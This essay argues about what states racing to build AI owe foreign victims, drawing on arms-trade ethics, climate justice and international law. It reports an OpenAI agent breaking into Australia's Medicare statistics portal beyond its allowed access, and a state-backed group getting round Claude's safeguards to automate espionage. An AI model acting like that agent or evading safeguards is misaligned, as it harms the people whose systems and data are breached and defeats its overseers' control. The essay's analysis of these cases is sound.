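A supplier's responsibility also depends on how much she contributes to the harm and how easily she could prevent it. A shop that sells a million kitchen knives can be practically certain that somebody will use one in a murder, but we don't blame the shop, because the murderer would otherwise have found another weapon and the shop can't tell which customer to refuse. Someone who sells explosives to anyone with cash has neither excuse, because few other things would do the same job and checking buyers is easy. An AI model that can both draft letters and break into computer networks is like a kitchen knife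 for most of its users, but for a few it is more like an explosive.

AI companies know that they have such users. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), criminals and other hostile users continually try to get round the company's safeguards.

Blaming the supplier takes nothing away from the misuser. The poisoner is guilty of murder whether or not the pharmacist helped him.

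### How AI reaches other people

A racing state's AI can reach misusers through paid access, published weights, theft or imitation.

A developer keeps the most control when it sells access to its model, because the model stays on its own computers and it can watch for abuse, refuse a customer or close an account. Unlike a shop that sells a knife, the developer serves its customer again every time he uses the model. Its duty is more like a bank's, which has to look out for money laundering for as long as an account is open.

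A company that publishes a model's weights can prevent misuse only before release, because afterwards it can neither monitor the users nor recall the model. CAISI, the American government body that tested DeepSeek's model, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American reference models.

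Publishing weights can also help people defend themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its defences in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics. Even if Delangue is right about the balance, a hospital that suffers an attack still has a complaint, despite the benefits to others.

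If someone steals a model, the thief does most of the wrong and the developer is one of his victims. But we also blame a gun owner who leaves a loaded gun in an unlocked car. Leading companies cannot yet keep their model weights safe from a determined state, so a government that knows this and still urges them to build more dangerous models shares some of the blame if one is stolen.

Methods are the hardest thing to contain. A rival can read a published paper, hire an engineer, train its own model on another model's answers, or learn from a competitor's success that something is possible. Preventing all this would take so much secrecy that safety research would be hidden too. Through the spread of its methods, the pioneer contributes very little to any one crime, but it might cause a great many to happen sooner.

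### How long a racing state can keep a capability to itself

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that since January the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from about three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. Under a stricter comparison, which required the open model's score to be higher than the leading model's, the gap was six months.

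Epoch warns that the true gap may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

Estimates of hacking ability are similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

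A government that knows these figures can't expect to keep a dangerous capability exclusive to its own companies for long. The United States cannot stop Chinese companies, which make some of the strongest open models, from publishing weights. The Chinese government can, so if it is racing, it bears more responsibility when someone misuses those models.

Epoch's figures do not show why the followers catch up, and the leader's responsibility depends on this. Suppose that a race produces a dangerous capability in January 2029 instead of January 2030. If the followers copy the leader four months later, anyone can have the capability by May 2029 instead of May 2030, so the race has given misusers an extra year. If the followers work independently and would reach it in May 2030 anyway, the race has given misusers no extra time. The gap has stayed at three or four months while the leading models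 have improved quickly, which fits the first explanation better. But leaders and followers may both be benefiting from the same published research and better chips.

A leading state could use the four months to warn other countries and help them repair their weaknesses before everyone has the tool. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. A racing state that spent those months only on building its next model would waste one of the few benefits its lead could bring to bystander nations.

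### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, having detected suspicious use of its model Claude in mid-September. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work of breaking in. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the targets included government agencies, big technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and that the attackers breached a small number of them.

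The victims were those organisations and anyone whose information they held. The spies and whoever sent them wronged these victims, but neither is likely to appear in a victim's court. Anthropic would be easier to bring to court. It stopped the campaign and published an account of it, which may help other companies recognise similar attacks but does not compensate the victims.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility is hard to judge from outside. It knew that hostile users were always trying to get round its safeguards, and if its own figure is right, its model made a very large contribution. But it did have safeguards, and it did detect the group. Only someone with access to its records could say whether it should have noticed sooner. The attribution to China also rests on an investigation by Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls on Chinese AI.

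The case is awkward for the argument that America must stay ahead so that the Chinese government cannot attack other countries with powerful AI. If Anthropic is right, a group working for that government got its help from a leading American product. Proponents of racing can answer that Anthropic could stop the group because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled, and that nobody could have cut the group off from a model with published weights. That answer is good while the best models are available only through paid access. But CAISI assessed that by June 2026 GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as an American model from that February, so a group that wants the same help today can probably get it without an American company's permission.

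### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, the intrusion came directly from the developer's AI agent, without a spy or criminal in between. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

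Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but considered the incident serious, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia still had grounds for complaint, just as a householder can complain about a burglar who reads his letters and takes nothing.

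OpenAI can't claim that it only enabled the breach, because it started the sequence of events that led to the portal and nobody outside the company misused the agent. If the agent's own choice broke the chain of causation, companies could escape responsibility by making their systems more independent, and victims would have to seek redress from an agent that can neither pay them nor go to prison. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

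The delay is easier to condemn than the break-in, because OpenAI chose it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail. OpenAI had a stronger duty to warn than a passer-by would have had, like the poisoner who can still warn the man about to drink from the teapot. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when one of OpenAI's agents later breached a New South Wales system, the company alerted the state government within 48 hours. So it could probably have warned Services Australia in August.

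OpenAI has answered for the breach mainly by apologising. Kwon began his evidence with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

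On 10 November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. It plans to create a regulator with the power to punish AI companies, and it will consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. It intends to introduce legislation in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they now decide for themselves whether to disclose them.

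An offence of this kind applies to companies, so it does not settle what the American government owes Australia, although international law may require states to control dangerous private activities. OpenAI flew a senior executive to Sydney to apologise, but Australia is a rich ally of the United States, and a poorer country might not have received the same attention. The company has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents.

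### The comparison with selling arms

Governments have long had to decide what they owe to the victims of the people they arm. If a state sells rifles to a dictator knowing that he will use them to kill protesters, it shares responsibility for the deaths he causes. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, forbids its members to authorise a sale if they know that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians. Members that are less certain must assess the danger and refuse the sale if the risk is too great.

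By this standard, a seller should investigate the buyer beforehand and stop deliveries if abuse begins. A seller who ignored clear warnings also owes the victims help afterwards. AI companies that sell access can do all of this, and they can cut off a customer more effectively than an arms dealer can, because rifles already delivered keep working. Published weights are harder to control than rifles, since anyone who has them can make unlimited copies. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to AI companies, because an arms exporter usually knows that its customer is an army, whereas a hostile user of an AI model may be one of millions of customers and tries to look like the rest.

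Arms sellers often say that the buyer would have bought elsewhere. Howard-Snyder's Franz could not excuse torturing a man by saying that Hans would otherwise have done it. The seller's excuse is a little better, because he does not kill anybody himself, and if another dealer would have supplied the same rifles on the same day, his refusal would have saved no one. That might reduce what he owes for the deaths, but it does not entitle him to profit from them. The excuse is also often false, because the next dealer may charge more, deliver later or sell worse rifles, and some of the protesters might have survived if he had refused.

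A state that leads an AI race cannot easily excuse itself by saying that misusers could have got the same AI elsewhere. It races to have AI that nobody else has, and while it succeeds, misusers have no other source. The excuse becomes available only when others catch up, which Epoch estimates takes about four months. If they catch up by copying the leader, the leader has helped to create the other source.

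### Dividing responsibility among misuser, company and state

When someone misuses an AI, that person bears the most responsibility. When there is no misuser, as in the Medicare case, the company bears the most. A company that sells access is responsible for abuse it could have foreseen and reasonably prevented, and one that publishes a model's weights is responsible for dangers that proper testing would have revealed before release.

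A government usually knows much less than the company about any particular user, so it is less to blame for any particular crime. But it influences how careful all its companies can be. A company that spends three more months on testing may lose its customers to a competitor, and only the government can remove that disadvantage, by requiring the same tests of every company. When competition makes caution too expensive for any one company, the state therefore bears more of the responsibility, especially if it has been urging its companies to hurry. The White House has a framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but it is voluntary and, The Next Web reports, does not so far seem to cover open models.

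The government may reply that it faces the same problem with its rival. That can be a fair excuse, but it is more convincing from a government that has offered its rival common rules, just as it would be more convincing from a company that had asked for regulation.

Shared responsibility does not make racing much easier to defend. Suppose all the added danger in the original example came from misuse. If killing foreigners counts twice as much as failing to save them, deaths that a state foreseeably enables might count about one and a half times as much. To justify racing, the government would then have to value each citizen as much as 34 foreigners. This is less than the 45 required if its own systems caused the deaths, but it is still an enormous preference.

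Foreign victims also need someone to compensate them when the misuser is a spy or has disappeared. A racing state could require its companies to insure against misuse abroad and let foreigners sue them in its courts. A hospital in Nairobi could then enforce a claim even if Kenya's parliament could not persuade an American executive to attend a hearing.

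## Climate emissions as a comparison for exported AI risk

When an American burns petrol, she gets the journey, but the carbon dioxide mixes into the whole atmosphere and makes heatwaves slightly worse in Kenya as well as at home. A state racing to develop AI also keeps most of the benefit and spreads the danger across the world. Philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about what emitters owe the people they harm, and lawyers have argued about cross-border pollution for even longer.

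### What emitters owe

Some economists wanted countries to cut greenhouse gases wherever this was cheapest. The philosopher Henry Shue objected in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) that this would ignore what the emissions are for. Stopping a poor farmer from growing rice, which releases methane, might cost less than persuading a rich commuter to give up a large car, but the farmer needs the rice to live. Shue calls the emissions people need for a minimally adequate life "subsistence emissions" and the rest "luxury emissions". He thinks it morally unacceptable to ask the poor to sacrifice subsistence emissions so that the affluent can keep their luxuries, according to the University of Edinburgh's description of a talk he gave, *PTRG 13 Oct 2017* (2017).

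In *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, Shue (2015) also rejects the idea that sovereignty entitles a nation to ignore the vital interests of people distant in space and time. This leaves some room for national partiality, since a government may secure necessities for its own people first, but not comforts if that deprives other people of necessities.

In a 2012 passage that Vance quotes, John Broome says that emissions "harm other people" and are an injustice to them. He distinguishes duties of justice, which we owe to particular people, from duties of goodness, which are to make the world better. He thinks a person can meet the duty of justice by offsetting, which means paying to remove or prevent as much carbon dioxide as she emits. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne removed in Norway can cancel a tonne emitted in Texas. A perfect offset prevents the harm, rather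 than compensating people who have suffered it.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011) describes climate change as a problem of buck-passing. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the people who emit it get cheap energy and leave much of the harm to later generations, who cannot vote, bargain or retaliate. Gardiner also warns of "moral corruption", in which people accept weak arguments because the arguments suit them. Foreigners in an AI race are in much the same position as future generations because they have no vote in the racing state. A government that accepts a low estimate of the danger because it wants to win is a good example of moral corruption.

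### Whether a small contribution harms anyone

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines going for a Sunday afternoon drive for fun in a car that uses a lot of petrol. No storm or drought would be any milder if he stayed at home, so he doubts that the drive harms anyone. He thinks governments have the main responsibility for climate change.

Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers casts doubt on the view that contributing to a harm isn't wrong if the contribution is too small to notice. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the electric current through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together they cause agony. It is hard to believe that none of them does anything wrong. Broome objects on different grounds, arguing that even a small emission can change the course of the weather. It might do great harm or prevent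 it, but on average it does harm.

Vance raises a problem for the claim that a pleasure drive harms people just by emitting carbon dioxide. Breathing and cooking emit it too, and nearly everyone thinks they are permissible. Cooking on a gas stove is perhaps a better example than breathing, because the carbon we breathe out came from crops that had recently taken it from the air. Shue's distinction suggests that cooking may do a little harm and still be justified, because people need to eat.

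Sinnott-Armstrong's argument does little to excuse a racing state. He was writing about one driver among billions, whereas the United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and either could greatly reduce the danger by changing its policy. A taxpayer or a junior engineer could more plausibly say that the race would go on just the same without them.

### An estimate of deaths per tonne

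In 2021 Daniel Bressler estimated how many people an extra tonne of carbon dioxide kills. He took DICE, a standard economic model of climate change that took little account of deaths, and added a function relating temperature to mortality. He then calculated how many more people would die by 2100 from one more tonne emitted in 2020. His central estimate was 0.000226 deaths, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. State of the Planet, a news site of Columbia University's climate school, reports that 4,434 tonnes equals the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, 15.6 Mexicans or 146.2 Nigerians.

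One American's lifetime emissions therefore correspond to 0.29 deaths. State of the Planet warns that this does not mean each living American will kill 0.29 people, because the figure describes the effect of adding 1,276 tonnes to the atmosphere in 2020. The estimate is also very uncertain. Bressler's range runs from minus 0.000171 to 0.000678 deaths per tonne, and at the low end extra carbon saves lives, presumably because milder winters kill fewer people. He counts only deaths from heat and cold, not those from floods, failed harvests or wars. His central figure also assumes a baseline path of future emissions, and an extra tonne would probably do less damage if the world cut emissions quickly.

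The estimate still gives a sense of scale. In the original example, racing causes 82 million expected deaths from the added risk of catastrophe. At Bressler's central rate, it would take about 364 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to kill as many people. That is about 1,040 tonnes for each of the state's 350 million citizens, or four-fifths of an average American's lifetime emissions. (Bressler's figure is for one extra tonne, so multiplying it this far is very rough.)

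Few governments defend high emissions as a right, and nearly all have accepted by treaty that the world must reduce its emissions. The comparison therefore gives at least as much reason to worry more about emissions as to conclude, as a proponent of racing might, that we should tolerate the race because we tolerate American emissions.

### From a Canadian smelter to the climate

The law of transboundary harm began with a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The United States complained, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. The United States helped to establish this principle,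 and bystander nations might now want to use it against the United States over AI risk.

The tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. No Kenyan could produce this for an AI catastrophe that had not happened.

Later rulings widened the principle. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, it said a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment.

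The fullest statement is the Court's opinion of July 2025, which the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) reproduces. The General Assembly had asked what states must do about climate change, and the Court answered that they have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty arises as soon as there is a risk of such harm. How strict it is depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay.

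States must carry out this duty with **due diligence**, a standard for their conduct rather than a guarantee of the result. A state has to:

- pass suitable laws and enforce them, on private companies as well as public bodies;
- seek out the scientific evidence it needs to judge the danger;
- assess the risks of particularly significant projects before they go ahead;
- warn and consult other states where necessary;
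- make a good-faith effort to agree on collective action, although it need not sign any particular treaty.

The Court expects more of states that have more money and expertise. If the same standard applied to AI, the United States and China would face its strictest requirements.

Some governments argued that states are not responsible for what private companies emit. The Court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies. It added that licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may be part of a wrongful failure to protect the climate. The parallel for AI would be a government that subsidises its AI companies and lets them skip safety tests. Its failure to regulate them would be wrongful whether or not it also shared responsibility for a particular crime someone committed with their AI.

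Other parts of the opinion would also help bystanders. A state can breach its duty before any damage occurs, because an injured state has to prove that the breach caused particular damage only if it seeks reparation. This fits the view that imposing reckless risks on people can wrong them even if they are never hurt. Every state has an interest in the climate, so even a state that has suffered no injury can demand that another stop breaching its obligations. If a similar rule covered AI, Kenya could complain before a disaster happened.

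But the Court was discussing the environment, and an AI system that shut down a hospital would not damage the climate. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted more relevant rules on preventing harm from hazardous activities. These protect people and property as well as the environment, and cover disastrous harm even when it is unlikely. They apply only to physical consequences, so they would fit an engineered pandemic better than the loss of call-centre jobs. States have never turned the draft into a treaty.

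On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the climate opinion (United Nations, *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*, 2026). The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" (quoted in IISD, *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change*). Vanuatu and its allies had toned the text down under pressure from major emitters, according to the Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026). Neither the opinion nor the resolution is binding, but Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes the resolution as a notable affirmation by states of what they think the law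 requires.

Enforcing such a duty against a racing state would be harder still. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so Kenya could not normally sue either there without its consent. National courts may not provide a remedy either. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, expects cross-border harms from AI to become more frequent and severe, and thinks that liability rules which stop at the border are increasingly inadequate.

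### Whether international law already requires states to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle and the right to life instead of the Trail smelter:

1. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
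2. This is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment, since treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also use it.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats that cross borders.
4. Human rights bodies have applied this duty to uncertain dangers. The UN Human Rights Committee, for example, has considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years in the future.
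5. AI might cause human extinction, so states must assess that risk and create a system of regulation, which would include licensing and supervision.

Druzin and colleagues accept that experts disagree even about whether the threat from AI exists. They compare this with the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when scientists were less sure that humans were warming the planet. Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations told the other negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Bystander nations could say the same about AI. Some expert opinion would also support them. Rendall and colleagues note that many signatories of a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war were independent of the industry.

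The claim that precaution is a general principle of international law is the weakest step in the argument. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. Some lawyers confine it to the environment, and others think it permits states to regulate but does not require them to. The Court's climate opinion strengthens the argument by treating precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires, but only for environmental harm.

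It is also unclear whether foreigners can claim a right to life against a distant government. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case that six young Portuguese people brought against 32 other countries over their emissions, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gives Druzin and colleagues better support. It has said that states can be responsible for serious damage abroad caused by activities in their territory. But the United States does not accept that court's jurisdiction, and China has never ratified the main UN treaty that contains the right to life. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

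Some critics say that precaution would sacrifice AI's certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, favours a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

A stronger objection for a proponent of racing is that domination by an authoritarian state would also be irreversible and of uncertain probability. If precaution requires action against both dangers, it does not settle whether a government should race. It does require the government to look for measures that reduce both, such as an agreement with the rival, and the duty to cooperate supports looking for them.

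### How far the comparison with carbon goes

Scientists can estimate how much each country has emitted, which the Court thought would help to divide responsibility among states, but nobody can measure a country's contribution to the risk of an AI catastrophe in this way. The harm from emissions also builds up gradually, so governments can watch the temperature rise and change course. Druzin and colleagues think humanity might have only one chance to keep a superintelligence under control. Uncertainty weakens any claim about how much danger racing adds, but acting early matters more because the harm would be sudden and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

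Climate ethicists also discuss how to divide the emissions the world can still safely produce. One answer is equal shares for everyone, which makes sense because oceans and forests absorb some carbon dioxide. A fair share of extinction risk makes much less sense. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations claimed the right to impose an independent 0.1% risk of extinction, the combined risk would be about 18%. A racing state that says its added risk is small is therefore claiming a privilege it could not safely allow every other country.

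Many countries emit greenhouse gases, so one that cuts its emissions makes little difference if the others carry on, and each is tempted to leave the effort to the rest. Few countries can build the most advanced AI, so restraint by one of them matters more, and an agreement between them is easier to negotiate and check. But having few racers does not make them trust each other, and a country that stops racing might put itself at its rival's mercy, which giving up coal would not do.

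A racing state could try to offset the danger it creates by paying for safety research or better protection against pandemics. Without a way to measure the danger or the reduction, nobody could tell whether they cancelled out. It is also doubtful that reducing one risk always makes up for increasing another. Repairing a stranger's brakes does not make it acceptable to speed past a school, even if the two together leave the town no more dangerous.

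The claim that racing reduces the danger from a rival's AI is like a claim about a carbon offset. It fails if the rival was not going to build a dangerous system, just as a carbon offset fails if it protects a forest that nobody was going to cut down.

**Danger to the racers themselves.** Rich countries can partly protect themselves from a warmer climate with air conditioning and sea walls, and many of the people who will suffer most live in poorer countries or have not been born. A runaway AI system would kill the racers' own citizens too. The racers therefore have less temptation to engage in what Gardiner calls buck-passing, and they have a selfish reason to stop, as Roussel and colleagues found in their model. But other people can still complain that the racers endanger them, even if the racers share the danger. A driver who speeds with his own children in the car may be less callous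 than one who speeds alone, but he endangers people in other cars just as much.

### Security as a need

Shue's distinction is a serious problem for opponents of racing, because subsistence can justify some harm to others and security may be just as important. Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that physical security and subsistence are both basic rights, since people need both to enjoy any other right. On this view, a government that races to save its citizens from war is meeting a vital need, as a poor family does when it cooks over a fire.

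But subsistence emissions do very little harm for the good they do. An average Nigerian's lifetime emissions cause about 0.007 deaths on Bressler's estimate. In the original example, racing kills about 22 foreigners for each citizen it saves on balance, more than 3,000 times as many. Even in the milder version, it kills about 1.2 foreigners for each citizen saved, about 170 times as many. Subsistence emissions would be much harder to defend if they caused deaths at either of these rates.

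As with self-defence, a need justifies harm only when there is no safer way to meet it. *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* points out that other sources of energy can now be as affordable and accessible as fossil fuels. A village with cheap solar panels still needs electricity, but it no longer needs coal to get it. A treaty that each side could verify would likewise remove the need to race. No such treaty exists yet, and many villages still lack solar panels, which gives stronger countries a reason to help provide these alternatives. A superpower that wants its rival to stop racing should offer it some security in return.

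How much of a race counts as subsistence depends on what the state is trying to get from it. Defending hospitals and power stations against AI-enabled attacks is close to subsistence. So is keeping up with a rival that has refused a treaty, if the state does no more than it needs to avoid domination. Racing to set global standards, capture the largest market share or secure lasting power over other countries is a luxury. *America's AI Action Plan* promised economic benefits and global influence as well as security, so much of the race it called for is closer to a luxury emission, even though the need for security is real.

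International law sets a similar test in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may plead necessity only if breaking an obligation is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of other states, and the survival of their people is surely such an interest. A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the emergency, and each superpower's AI programme contributes to the other's fear.
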